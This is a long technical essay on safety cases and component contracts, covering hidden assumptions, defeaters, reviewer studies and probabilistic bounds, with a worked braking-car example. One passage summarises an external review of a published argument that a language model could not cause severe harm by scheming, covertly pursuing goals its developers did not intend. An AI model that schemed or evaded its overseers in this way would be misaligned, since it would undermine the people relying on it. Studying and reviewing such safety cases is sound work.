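| Boundary: visibility | Visibility is at least 60 m wherever people drive the car | Fog records | Carmaker |
| Boundary: road | The road is dry whenever people drive the car | Weather records | Carmaker |

The refinement modules matter even though the statements they connect often contain the same numbers, because those numbers can refer to different things. Suppose the brake supplier counts the 0.5 s from the moment the order reaches the brakes, while the controller's proof counts from the moment the controller sends it. If the message takes 0.04 s to cross the car's network, the total delay is 0.54 s. In the worst case the car needs 10.8 + 33.3 = 44.1 m to stop and has only 44 m, so it hits the obstacle at about 1.3 m/s. Both component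 modules are correct, and only the module for the link between them gives anyone a reason to measure the network delay.

Together, the eleven modules establish that the car stops if the assumptions in its own contract hold. The last four rows of the table list the residual assumptions, which a safety case for public roads must also support. The carmaker has to provide this support because the suppliers do not know where it will sell the car. Similarly, the prime contractor for Flight 501 had to support the assumption that horizontal velocity would stay within its limit.

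Weather records show that the last claim in the table is false, so the carmaker has to change the design. If it adds the rain sensor and the 16 m/s limit, it needs new modules for both, a new brake contract for wet roads and a proof for the lower speed. The perception module can stay as it is if its contract does not change and the sensor also meets the contract in rain.

### Inside the controller's module

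A reviewer who sees only a circle marked "proof" in a safety argument diagram cannot tell which assumptions the proof used. *Safety Cases for the Formal Verification of Automatically Generated Code* (Basir, 2010) addresses this problem for programs written by code generators. Engineers typically have no assurance that a generator's output is correct, so they rely on proofs about each program. But these proofs are often complex and may depend on assumptions that nobody has justified.

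Basir's method converts the proof itself into GSN. It works on natural-deduction proofs, whose steps resemble ordinary reasoning, and has templates for each kind of step. For example, one proves "P and Q" by proving each part, and "if P then Q" by supposing P and deriving Q. Each branch of such a proof, followed back from the conclusion, ends in a logical axiom, a temporary supposition like this P, or an outside statement that the proof does not support. According to Basir, the resulting safety case reveals these top-level assumptions and external dependencies.

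For the braking controller, the conclusion that the car stops in time rests on three smaller results:

- The car travels at most 10 m before the brakes act, which uses the limits on speed and delay.
- It travels at most 33.3 m while braking, which uses the limits on speed and deceleration.
- The obstacle is at least 44 m away when the controller orders braking, which uses the limit on distance error.

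The structure shows which results depend on each assumption. Two of the three use the speed limit, which helps explain why exceeding it by only 1% breaks the guarantee.

Basir applied the approach to generated code for guidance, navigation and control in NASA's Project Constellation, and to code that estimates a spacecraft's orientation in deep space. A diagram with every logical step would be too long to read, so the method merges consecutive steps. The method can reveal only assumptions that appear in the proof.

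### Contracts between arguments

A *GSN contract* connects arguments by recording how a goal in one module supports a goal in another. An assume-guarantee contract describes a component and can exist without any safety case, whereas a GSN contract may concern claims unrelated to a component's behaviour, such as the competence of the test staff. McGeorge and Glomsrud use assume-guarantee contracts to determine what each component module must show, and their refinement modules are GSN contracts.

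In 2001, Tim Kelly of the University of York proposed recording contracts between argument modules in a table that lists the matched goals and the context that the modules' authors consider consistent. *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, by Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, describes how a consortium of aerospace companies tried these tables on a modular safety argument for an aircraft system, with funding from the UK Ministry of Defence. The engineers were unsure what to put in the tables and struggled to fit everything in. The tables had no place for the reasoning that leads from one goal to another, and nothing in the GSN diagram showed that a table existed.

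The consortium, working with Kelly, replaced each table with a small GSN module. The goal that needs support is at the top, the goal that supports it is at the bottom, and a strategy and justification explain the step between them. The module that needs support refers only to the contract, so a team can change where the support comes from without editing that module.

In Fenn and colleagues' example, software applications share an aircraft computer. The applications' safety argument depends on the computer's architecture preventing them from communicating except through defined channels. The architecture's argument contains a goal about partitioning, which keeps applications apart, but a context element lower in that argument restricts the result to two partitions, p and q. Someone who compared only the wording of the two goals would miss this restriction, so the contract has to include context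 from above each goal and any restrictions from below the supporting goal. A brake supplier's goal of 6 m/s² on dry roads could have a similar restriction two levels down, perhaps to tyres with plenty of tread.

Kelly had asked that the context of all participating modules be consistent. Fenn and colleagues consider a direct match unrealistic when different teams write the modules. They ask instead that the supporting goal be sufficient within the context of the goal it supports, and that the two goals' contexts not contradict each other. They acknowledge that arguing this is still complex and needs further work.

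### Components that come before their system

Suppliers often develop a component before they know which vehicles will use it. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, allows for this with the *safety element out of context*. The supplier makes assumptions about what future vehicles will require of the component and the conditions they will use it in, and bases its safety evidence on them. The integrator, the company that builds the component into a vehicle, must then check these assumptions against its own design to determine whether it can reuse the component with its evidence. The element can be part of a system but not an entire "item", the standard's term for a system that provides a complete function, so the braking controller could qualify but the whole emergency brake could not.

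Reusing safety evidence matters because the evidence is expensive to produce. *A Method to Generate Reusable Safety Case Argument-Fragments from Compositional Safety Analysis* (Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, 2016) cites estimates of more than $100 per line of code for verification documents, and up to $1,000 for highly critical software. The paper distinguishes two kinds of contract to make the integrator's check systematic. The assumptions of a *strong contract* must hold in every system that uses the component. A *weak contract* offers its guarantee only in systems that also meet its own, more specific assumptions.

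The braking controller's strong contract could assume that distance readings arrive in metres and guarantee an order for full braking at 46 m. One weak contract would guarantee that the car stops in time from speeds up to 20 m/s with braking of 6 m/s², and another from speeds up to 16 m/s with braking of 4 m/s². Both would keep the conditions on distance error, delay and the obstacle. A delivery van with weaker brakes and a 16 m/s limiter could use the second weak contract. The faster model that travels at 30 m/s meets the assumptions of the strong contract but not those of either weak one, so the integrator would have no contract to support the claim that it stops in time.

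*Tool-Supported Safety-Relevant Component Reuse*, by the same group, describes software that performs this check. A single vehicle often cannot meet the assumptions of all the weak contracts, so a tool that required them all to hold would reject it. One solution is to keep only the weak contracts whose assumptions hold in the vehicle. Another is to replace each weak contract (A, G) with (true, A ⇒ G), which moves the assumption into the guarantee, as saturation does. The check can then include every contract, but it doesn't show which ones apply, which the integrator needs to know to select the right evidence.

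The group also generates parts of the safety argument from the contracts. In *Generation of Safety Case Argument-Fragments from Safety Contracts* (2014), the top goal is that the component meets its safety requirements. Three goals support it: the strong contracts are satisfied, the relevant weak contracts meet the requirements, and the contracts do not contradict each other. Each contract then needs its own evidence, and its assumptions need support from other components' contracts. Where evidence is missing, the method leaves an undeveloped goal to alert the safety manager.

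The example is a system in Scania trucks that estimates how much fuel is left. If the gauge reads too high, the truck may run out of fuel on a motorway. The requirement allows the estimate to deviate by up to 5%, and the estimator's weak contract guarantees a deviation of at most 1%. A fuel-consumption signal accurate to 1%, with suitable tank settings, is one way to meet that contract's assumptions. The engine management system's contract guarantees a signal accurate to 0.4% if its engine data are less than 0.3 s old. Each guarantee is therefore tighter than it needs to be, and simulations support both contracts. The contracts give the components' actual accuracy rather than this truck's requirement, so they can also support a different requirement in another vehicle.

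These rules handle residual assumptions less well. They put each contract's assumptions into context elements and add a goal only where another component's contract supports an assumption. No component guarantees a dry road, so that condition would appear only as context, where a reviewer could mistake it for a limit on scope. The 2016 method creates a goal for each assumption that the new system satisfies, but it leaves contracts with unsatisfied assumptions out of the argument, so engineers have to deal with them elsewhere.

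### The wheel-loader study

Šljivo and colleagues tried the 2016 method on a compact wheel loader, a construction vehicle with a lifting arm. The hazard was that the arm might move when it should not, which is serious because these machines also work among pedestrians. The reused component automatically moves the arm to a preset position. Its developers had built it independently of this loader, with its own analysis of how failures spread.

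The analysis consists of rules that link failures at a component's inputs to failures at its outputs. A signal can be missing, present when it should be absent, early, late, obviously wrong or subtly wrong. Each of the positioning component's five inputs can be correct or fail in one of these six ways, which gives 7⁵ = 16,807 combinations. Engineers cannot write a rule for every combination, so they leave out failures they consider impossible or irrelevant. Here, they had no rules for a wrong value in the operator's request signal.

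Such an omission is harmless only if the failure cannot occur in the new vehicle. Šljivo and colleagues therefore made the list of analysed failures the assumption of a strong contract. If another vehicle can produce an unlisted failure, its engineers have to extend the analysis or add a part that blocks the failure. In an earlier, simpler study, the group had assumed that the component and system analyses covered the same failures, but this proved difficult in a realistic case.

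Šljivo and colleagues conclude that, if the strong assumptions hold, engineers can still analyse the system when its parts have not all been analysed for the same failures, and can reuse the component's safety evidence. They found that the arm's control unit would not omit commands or send wrong ones under the failures considered. It could still send a command when it should send none, unless the rest of the vehicle supplied, among other things, a correct ground speed. They recorded this dependence as a weak contract and generated an argument about wrong values.

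The method was feasible on part of one industrial controller. Šljivo and colleagues had no access to the program's code and could not fully establish that the failure rules were correct or complete. They do not generalise their findings to other kinds of reuse.

The tool study used the same loader with four weak contracts, which differed in whether the vehicle can travel at high speed and whether the operator can change the arm's preset position. This loader reaches 70 km/h, its arm may move only below 20 km/h, and the preset position is fixed. The tool found only one contract valid, which also requires a correct ground-speed sensor, and generated an argument from that contract only.

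### Objections to safety contracts

In *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, Graydon and Bate examine the plan to reuse components together with their safety evidence. They see several difficulties but propose repairs rather than giving up contracts.

One problem is that people can misread a contract. In one example, engineers believe that a sensor program produces no output after a hardware error, when it actually reports the highest possible value, so they may miss a hazard. The braking car could have the same problem with the word "distance". If the sensor supplier measures from a lens 1.5 m behind the front bumper and the controller's proof measures from the bumper, an obstacle 44 m from the lens is only 42.5 m from the bumper. In the worst case, the car hits it at about 3 m/s. The best reply is that a refinement module requires someone to compare the two meanings, and Jackson's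 designations give that person something definite to compare. A formal language would not be enough, because both suppliers could use the same variable for different distances.

Graydon and Bate also argue that safety is a property of the whole system. A program that estimates fuel has no mass or energy and cannot hurt anyone by itself. It becomes dangerous only if it misleads a driver, the vehicle runs out of fuel, and the loss of engine power makes a heavy vehicle hard to control. A supplier who writes safety contracts for unknown vehicles is therefore guessing what those vehicles will need. In a shorter paper, *On the Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, they advise against labelling a reusable component's contracts as safety contracts.

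This is a good reason not to substitute a set of contracts for hazard analysis. Graydon and Bate propose a new analysis for each system, which can start from the existing contracts. For example, if the carmaker discovers that stability control sometimes releases the brakes during an emergency stop on a slippery surface, it can add an assumption that stability control leaves at least 6 m/s² of braking, and support that assumption in a new refinement module. The contracts could not have revealed the interaction, but the carmaker can use them to record it and assign responsibility for it.

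Some guarantees depend on conditions too specific for wide reuse. A program's run time depends on the compiler, its settings and the processor. Graydon and Bate give a contract that guarantees a run time of at most 1 ms. It assumes version 4.2 of the GCC compiler without optimisation, one model of processor at 200 ± 4 MHz, no caches and no interruptions. Few other systems will meet all these conditions. A bound loose enough to hold on every processor would be easy to reuse but of little value in a safety argument. Engineers need to repeat even functional tests after compiling the same source code for a new processor.

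They therefore separate the reusable evidence from the rest. One argument module contains claims that hold on any platform, for example that the test plan covers the requirements. Another is a template that the integrator fills in with new test results. Each contract also has a status field and a confidence field, the latter much like the label that Damm wanted. The 1 ms figure would be "informative only", so an engineer could use it to choose a component but not as evidence that the finished system is fast enough. This saves less work than full reuse would, but it prevents the integrator from relying on tests of a different machine.

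Finally, a contract that lists every assumption about its platform may be too long to read and understand. Many of these assumptions appear in most of a component's contracts, so Graydon and Bate suggest giving them short names, such as PA2 for "the processor has a single core". The integrator can then check each shared assumption once per system instead of once per contract. This shortens the contracts, but someone still has to check every assumption.

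Checking everything on the list would not be enough either. Graydon and Bate point out that nobody can prove that a formal model does not oversimplify the world, and that developers cannot reliably name everything their software depends on. They therefore want the integrator to search for violations of unstated assumptions as well.

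## Finding assumptions that the contract leaves out

An integrator who sets out to look for unstated assumptions needs to know what a correct contract check can miss. The braking car could pass every check and still cause a crash for any of these reasons:

- Nobody wrote the assumption down. The supplier tested cool brakes, but after a long descent the brakes are hot and deliver only 5 m/s². On a dry road, the car hits the obstacle at about 7.7 m/s.
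- A written assumption is false, like "the road is dry" on a rainy day.
- The guarantee holds vacuously. A modeller thinking in km/h fixes the car's speed at 72 in a model that uses m/s. No run meets the limit of 20 m/s, so the theorem prover accepts any guarantee.
- The property is the wrong one. On a bend, a radar picks up the reflection from a parked car that is straight ahead of the sensor but beside the road. The controller brakes fully, which its guarantee permits, and the car behind runs into it.
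- Components affect each other outside their interfaces. The brake pump draws so much current that the supply voltage dips and the distance sensor restarts. The controller loses the obstacle and releases the brakes. No contract mentions voltage.

People can at least test an assumption that someone has written down. The other faults require a search.

### Working back from the accident

In a hazard analysis, engineers start with a description of the system and a list of harmful events, and list what could cause each event. They can then turn these causes into assumptions and guarantees.

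In *Deriving Safety Contracts to Support Architecture Design of Safety Critical Systems*, Šljivo, Jaradat and colleagues derive assumptions from a hazard analysis of an aircraft's wheel brakes. One hazard is a slow response, which could cause a collision during taxiing, so they require a braking command within 10 ms of the pedal signal. They draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to combinations of causes. The delay could arise in the control unit, in the hydraulics or in the link between them. They turn each cause into an assumption with a time limit: 4 ms for the control unit, 4 ms for the hydraulics and 0.1 ms for the link, with another 1 ms for the emergency mode.

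The fault tree did not supply every assumption. Šljivo and colleagues also had to assume a particular processor platform and compiler, which a causal analysis can easily omit. They conclude that one can judge a contract's completeness only against a reference such as a failure analysis, and that the reference may itself be incomplete. They also try to reduce the number of assumptions to find by adding a "safety kernel", a small, simple mechanism that checks the data leaving a module and depends on little else.

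An engineer can search for causes more systematically by checking every signal against the six failure types from the wheel-loader study, such as missing, late and subtly wrong signals. The braking contracts already deal with a late response and a subtly wrong distance. Asking about a signal that appears when it shouldn't leads the engineer to the parked car's reflection. Asking about a missing signal leads to the sensor that restarts, but doesn't reveal that the brake pump is the cause.

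System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT, also looks for accidents in which no component fails. It has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives orders to whom and what information comes back.
3. For each order, ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
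4. Work out scenarios that could lead to each dangerous case.

In the car example, an engineer considering "stopped too soon" looks for reasons the controller might release the brakes before standstill, and one is the power supply. The engineer therefore adds the assumption that the voltage stays above the sensor's minimum during full braking, which the designer of the power supply has to support. The engineer also asks when giving the order would be dangerous, and so has to consider the car behind. The control structure also includes the driver, who may have heated the brakes on the way down the hill. But analysts can ask only about the orders they have drawn in the control structure, and the fourth step has no rule for deciding when the list of scenarios is complete.

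### Testing the contract against its model

Some faults are easier to find by computer. Given the model and the contract, a vacuity check looks for a run in M ∩ A. It returns one, called a witness, or reports that none exists, as it would for the car with its speed fixed at 72. The engineer should ask for a witness in which the controller orders braking, so that the run also exercises the guarantee. Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported in the 1990s that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the modelled environment.

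Engineers can also negate each assumption in turn, keep the others and repeat the proof. If the proof fails, the tool may return a counterexample, which shows a failure that the assumption rules out. If the proof still succeeds, the guarantee holds in the model whether or not that assumption is true. The assumption may be redundant, or the model may omit the effect that makes it matter. Suppose an engineer adds "the road is dry" to the controller's contract, but the model sets braking at 6 m/s² on every surface. The proof still succeeds when "the road is dry" is negated, because the model cannot represent the wet-road crash.

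The analysis has assumptions too. Hugues and Procter (2023), in *Contracts in System Development*, use the term "analysis contract" for what an analysis assumes about the model it works on, and note that such contracts are often implicit. The stopping-distance calculation, for example, assumes that the controller reads the distance continuously. A real program reads it at intervals, and at 20 m/s the vehicle covers the 0.7 m to spare in about 0.033 s. A controller that takes fewer than 30 readings per second could therefore brake too late, even if every assumption in its contract is true.

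Simulation can suggest assumptions that nobody has listed. In 2020 Sara Mohammadinejad, Jyotirmoy Deshmukh and Aniruddh Puranic published a method that starts from a set of input signals and a requirement on the output. A simulator labels each input "good" if the output meets the requirement and "bad" if not. The algorithm then tries a series of formulas in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about how quantities change over time, and uses decision trees to set the numbers in them. The resulting formula separates good inputs from bad ones and is a candidate assumption about the environment. EPIcuRus, a tool that Khouloud Gaaloul and colleagues published in the same year, adds a model checker to test whether the learned assumption is sufficient to guarantee the requirement. A later version can learn conditions that combine several signals in one expression, as the car's stopping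 inequality does.

The braking car's contracts include no assumption about slope. If the simulator includes hills, this kind of learning could reveal that the road must not descend by more than about 1.2% when every other quantity is at its limit. A steeper descent cancels enough of the braking to use up the 0.7 m margin.

### Defeaters

People also notice problems that they cannot yet model. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains how to record such doubts as defeaters. Assurance 2.0 is a method for building assurance cases in which developers must also look for reasons to reject their own argument.

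A reviewer can attach a doubt to any part of the argument, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Someone then investigates, usually by turning the doubt into a more specific claim, such as "the supplier tested only cool brakes", and building a small argument for or against it. If the defeater is true, the developers must change the argument, and perhaps the car, or accept the flaw as a residual risk and justify why it is small enough. If the defeater is false, they can keep it with its refutation for later readers. Until they resolve it, the challenged claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the safety case. In GSN, by contrast, experts judge how a challenge affects the rest of the argument.

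*Eliminative argumentation*, which John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed, builds the main argument itself from defeaters. The author lists the reasons why the system could be unsafe and refutes them one by one. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that one could establish a theory by refuting every reason why it might be false. If D₁ to Dₙ are the listed reasons, refuting all of them establishes safety only if

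unsafe ⇒ D₁ ∨ … ∨ Dₙ

so the author also has to argue that the list is complete. Knowing that each Dᵢ would make the system unsafe is not enough. To conclude from this alone that the system is safe when every Dᵢ is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent, against which Bloomfield and colleagues warn.

Their report covers how to represent and resolve defeaters but leaves the systematic search for them to a later report. They compare that search to hazard analysis. Hazard analysis works well with defeaters because it supplies doubts, and recording those doubts as defeaters keeps them visible until someone has answered them.

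Based on a review of 46 papers, *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) describes current practice in recording defeaters as largely ad hoc. It proposes a standard card based on 16 criteria. Among other things, the card records who raised the doubt, which version of the system it applies to, why the developers accepted or dismissed it, and what should prompt them to reconsider it. For the decision to leave BH unprotected on Ariane 4, the card could have listed a new trajectory as a reason to reconsider. Gohar and colleagues applied the cards to two systems but have not yet tested them with users.

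### What reviewers find

There is little evidence on how well people find gaps in safety arguments. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, describes how two of its authors independently read three real safety cases and marked faulty reasoning. They chose cases that a reader without expert knowledge of the field could follow. The overlap in this table is calculated from their totals.

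| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Distinct fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller vertical distances between aircraft over Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2, after the reviewers withdrew one |
| Air traffic management for all of Europe's airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

In the first case, all four shared findings concerned evidence that does not support its intended claim. Reviewer A made ten findings of other types and reviewer B made three, with none in common.

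Both reviewers noticed that the step from safe regions to a safe airspace was missing any account of how the regions interact, for instance when a controller in one region hands an aircraft over to the next. This gap resembles the braking car's voltage problem. The reviewers found it from the structure of the whole-airspace argument, without specialist knowledge of air traffic control. In the waste-store case, reviewer A questioned the assumption that future people will have only present-day technology or moderate developments of it. Greenwell and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to avoid.

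The study had no list of known faults to check against, so it cannot show how many faults both reviewers missed. An experiment with planted faults could show this, but suitable participants are hard to find. *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence* (2014) proposed testing whether regulators can judge the strength of a safety argument, but described it as extremely unlikely that enough of them would take part for a statistically significant result. Another difficulty was writing test arguments that have a "right" assessment.

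Reviewers who did not build the system may notice more missing assumptions, because they have less reason to want the argument to succeed. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends appointing internal challengers, who are experts from the same organisation with no direct part in building the safety case.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed a safety case published by Google DeepMind. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). It reasoned that such harm would require both exceptional stealth and an awareness of its own situation, and that the model did not have enough of both. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. They first read it separately, then built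 their own account of how harm could occur and looked for counter-examples.

Barrett and colleagues found that the case did not describe the environment. "Internal deployment" could mean a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The case also assumes that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. As counter-examples, the reviewers cite a faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024 and a software error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. Neither accident required stealth. CrowdStrike is the better counter-example because the update caused estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone, while Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

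This review shows that outsiders can find important gaps in a few months, even with little help from the developer. As with the fallacy study, nobody knows what share of the gaps the reviewers found.

### Language models that propose defeaters

Language models can produce many possible objections, or defeaters, with little effort. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports on 171 defeaters that GPT-4, a 2023 model, generated for arguments from two assurance cases, one for an adaptive cruise control system and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Each defeater had to state what was wrong, where and why. Reviewers found concrete information on all three points in about 52% of them, and judged about 5% to be beyond repair, for example because of incoherence. In a separate study, eight practitioners used the tool while developing assurance cases and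 added about 32% of its suggestions. Viger counts about 23% of the defeaters in that study as unique to the people and about 30% as unique to the model, which is a good reason to use both.

Viger argues that a mistaken suggestion creates false doubt rather than false confidence, because engineers treat defeaters as questions to review. This is convincing for a single suggestion, but a long list of plausible objections could still give a team false confidence if the team takes the list as a sign that the search was thorough.

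The quality ratings are also less reliable than the percentages suggest. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, reanalysed the scores of 0, 1 or 2 that two reviewers gave each part of each defeater. For the "why" part in the cruise control case, the reviewers agreed on 42 of 75 defeaters (56%), when chance alone would produce about 57%. Across the two systems and three parts, Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44.

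Rohlinger and colleagues then trained classifiers to do the scoring and reported an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. They seem to have counted a prediction as correct if it matched either reviewer, and the test set consisted mostly of defeaters on which the reviewers had disagreed. If one reviewer gave a 1 and the other a 2, any prediction except 0 would count as correct. The same model scored between 0.43 and 0.69 against each reviewer separately, so it is a poor substitute for reliable human judgement.

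None of these figures measures whether a model finds an assumption that is actually missing. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) uses a more suitable design, though not on safety cases. It edits research papers so that their logic no longer holds, then measures how automatically generated reviews change. The reviewing systems failed to detect the faulty logic. One could likewise delete an assumption from a sound safety case and count how often a person or a model notices. Newer models may do much better than the ones in these studies, and this test would show whether they do.

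### When to stop searching

Rushby describes the problem as exploring potentially infinite spaces with finite resources, and considers it reasonable to spend those resources in proportion to the risk. But a team also needs some indication of how much it has missed.

The overlap between independent searches gives a rough one. Suppose one reviewer finds n₁ faults, another finds n₂, and m faults are on both lists. The second reviewer found a fraction m/n₁ of the first one's faults. If that is also the fraction of all faults that the second reviewer found, the total is about

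n₁n₂/m

Biologists use this formula to estimate animal populations. For the whole-airspace safety case it gives 10 × 8 / 4 = 20 faults, about six more than the two reviewers found. The figure is only illustrative, because the formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all faults are equally hard to find. Reviewers with the same training or beliefs tend to miss the same things, which makes the estimate too low. On Ariane 5, for example, partners at several contractual levels all accepted that BH needed no protection.

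The carmaker could reasonably claim to have searched enough if it meets these conditions:

- Engineers have asked the failure questions about every signal and the STPA questions about every order, and have run vacuity and negation checks on every proof.
- People who did not design the car have searched independently, and the latest search found no new assumption that would change the design.
- Every defeater has an answer, or a named person has accepted it as a residual risk.
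- The safety case lists the changes that require a new search, such as a faster car or a different sensor.

Meeting these conditions would support a claim that the search was thorough, but would not prove that it found everything. That proof would need a list of everything that can affect the car, which would have to come from a model or from people's knowledge, and either may leave something out.

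## How doubt about assumptions adds up

However thoroughly the carmaker searches, the assumptions it lists will be probably but not certainly true. Elementary probability sets an upper limit on the combined effect of these doubts.

If the proof is right and every assumption holds, the car stops in time. So whenever the car fails to stop, at least one assumption was false or the proof was wrong. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a rule called Boole's inequality. Therefore

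P(G fails) ≤ P(A₁ false) + … + P(Aₙ false) + P(proof or its tools wrong)

The illustrative figures below are for a case where the carmaker sells the car only in a dry region, a limiter reliably holds the speed to 20 m/s, and the components meet their contracts.

| What could be wrong | Chance per approach | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| The road is not dry | 0.02 | 77% |
| The obstacle moves, or appears within 60 m | 0.005 | 19% |
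| Visibility is below 60 m | 0.001 | 4% |
| The proof or its tools are wrong | 0.0001 | 0.4% |
| Total | 0.0261 | |

The car therefore stops in time on at least 97.4% of approaches. Halving the doubt about the road would lower the total doubt to 0.0161, while a perfect proof would lower it only to 0.0260.

The chance of a crash may be much lower than the total, because a false assumption does not always lead to a crash. For example, a car doing 15 m/s on a wet road still stops in time. The sum also counts an approach twice if two assumptions fail on it, but this matters little when the doubts are small. If the four assumptions failed independently, the chance of at least one failing would be 0.02597, almost the same as the sum.

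The four numbers mix frequencies with degrees of belief. The figure for the road is a frequency, which the carmaker can estimate from weather records. The 0.0001 for the proof is a degree of belief, because the proof is either right or wrong for every car. Adding the two can describe uncertainty about the next approach, but the sum does not show that wet roads affect some cars on some days, while a wrong proof could affect the whole fleet. The sum also omits hot brakes and anything else that nobody listed.

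### Satisfying a contract is not the same as stopping

A *probabilistic contract* requires "A implies G" to hold with probability at least p, and every run in which A is false counts towards p.

Suppose a car drives where the road is wet on 95% of approaches, and its controller never brakes at all. It still satisfies the braking contract with a probability of at least 95%, because the contract assumes a dry road. A reader who takes that figure for the chance of a safe stop has made a serious mistake. The correct step is

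P(G) ≥ P(A implies G) + P(A) − 1

This is the sum bound again. It gives 0.95 + 0.05 − 1 = 0 for the controller that never brakes, so the contract provides no assurance. It gives 0.9999 + 0.974 − 1 = 0.9739 for the proven controller in the dry region, which matches the table. A safety case that gives a high probability for a contract therefore also has to give the probability of the assumption.

### Combining proofs, tests and declared assumptions

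Few systems have a proof for every component, so a practical method has to combine proofs with weaker evidence. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, describe a tool that does this. It builds on Scenic, a programming language for describing random scenes, such as traffic in various kinds of weather. Each piece of evidence gives a lower bound p on the probability that a component satisfies its contract, and a confidence c that the bound is correct. The evidence can take three forms:

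- A proof gives p = 1 if the proof checker Lean 4 accepts it, and 0 otherwise.
- Simulated runs give a value of p that depends on how many runs there were and how many passed.
- A declared assumption has whatever p and c the user enters.

When two components with bounds p₁ and p₂ work together, the tool gives their composed contract the bound p₁ + p₂ − 1, so the doubts add up. This rule does not require the components to fail independently.

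A new operation, *weak merge*, saves testing. It combines two contracts for the same component that cover different conditions, and promises that at least one guarantee holds whenever at least one assumption does. If p₁ applies where A₁ holds and p₂ applies everywhere else, the merged contract has the bound

p₁ × P(A₁) + p₂ × (1 − P(A₁))

If the first contract has a proof, p₁ is 1. The tool can then count every scene in which A₁ holds as a pass without simulating it, provided that the start of the scene shows whether A₁ will hold.

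Vin and colleagues apply this to a car that must stay more than 5 m behind the car in front. Its perception system takes the median of three distance readings. The radar's maker guarantees an error of at most 0.1 m if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees the same if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are within 0.1 m of the truth, so the median is too. Both apply in 35% of the scenes, so all the simulation time can go to the other 65%.

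After eight hours of simulation, the bound for the perception system was 95.59%. Vin and colleagues proved the control system's contract and assumed that the brakes meet theirs with 99% probability. The bound for the car is therefore 95.59 + 99 − 100 = 94.59%. Without the makers' guarantees, the same amount of testing gave a bound of 91.55%. With them, the bound passed that figure within 15 minutes.

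In the assurance cases that Vin and colleagues print, the 91.55% also comes from composed contracts, with the same proof for the control system and the same assumption about the brakes. Only the perception system differs. The study therefore measures the benefit of the sensor guarantees, not of composition as a whole, although Vin and colleagues describe it as a comparison with testing the whole system. Perception failed in 197 of the 3,643 simulated runs that counted, and at that failure rate even unlimited testing would raise the 91.55% only to about 95.4%.

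The second study does compare composition with testing the whole system. A drone has to fly along a wall without coming within 1 m of the wall or the ground. It finds its position by satellite and by camera. The guarantees for both sensors and for the drone's response to commands hold when reception is good and wind is moderate, which is the case in 53% of the scenes. After eight hours, the bound from composition was 99.81%, compared with 99.61% from testing the whole system alone, both at 99.9% confidence.

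No simulated drone run failed in either version. With n passes and no failures, the lower bound on the pass rate at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n), which depends only on the number of passes. Testing alone produced 1,752 passes. The other method simulated 1,738 runs and counted another 1,980 as passes because the guarantees covered them. The entire gain in the bound therefore depends on those guarantees, which the assurance case treats as certain. If there were a 0.4% chance that they fail in the conditions they cover, the bound would fall by 0.53 × 0.4, or about 0.2 percentage points, which would cancel the gain.

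Vin and colleagues wrote the car's proofs by hand, which took significant time. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes. Using AI to write the proofs should not add doubt, because ScenicProver generates the statements to prove and Lean checks every proof.

The 99.8% confidence for the car comes from multiplying the two confidences, 0.999 × 0.999, which assumes that the separate pieces of evidence are independent. The assumption makes almost no difference here, because adding the two doubts of 0.1% gives a total doubt of 0.2%, and so the same 99.8% confidence, without requiring independence.

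The results apply only to the simulated systems. Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work, which is a larger omission. A safety case would need another term in the sum for the chance that the simulator misrepresents real sensors or real weather, and simulated runs alone cannot estimate that chance. The car's own contract also has assumptions, including limits on how fast both cars drive and how hard they brake. The 94.59% is the probability that the car keeps its distance *or* at least one of these assumptions is false.

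### When one cause defeats several assumptions

Fog reduces visibility and can leave the road damp, so it can make two of the braking car's assumptions false at once. The sum bound still holds, because overlapping failures can only make the sum too high. If the road is wet on every approach with poor visibility, the 0.001 for visibility is already part of the 0.02 for the road, and the total drops to 0.0251.

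The individual numbers are more likely to be wrong. The table should use the share of *approaches* that happen in fog, but weather records give the share of *hours*. Drivers see obstacles later in fog, so the emergency brake is needed more often. If an hour of fog produces ten times as many emergency approaches as a clear hour, the share of approaches in fog is about 0.0099 rather than 0.001. Several estimates can also be wrong for the same reason, for example if the figures for rain and fog both come from a weather station in an unusually dry valley.

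An average over all approaches also hides how failures cluster. On a foggy morning, every car on the road loses its guarantee at the same time, so the risk that morning may be unacceptable even if the yearly average looks acceptable.

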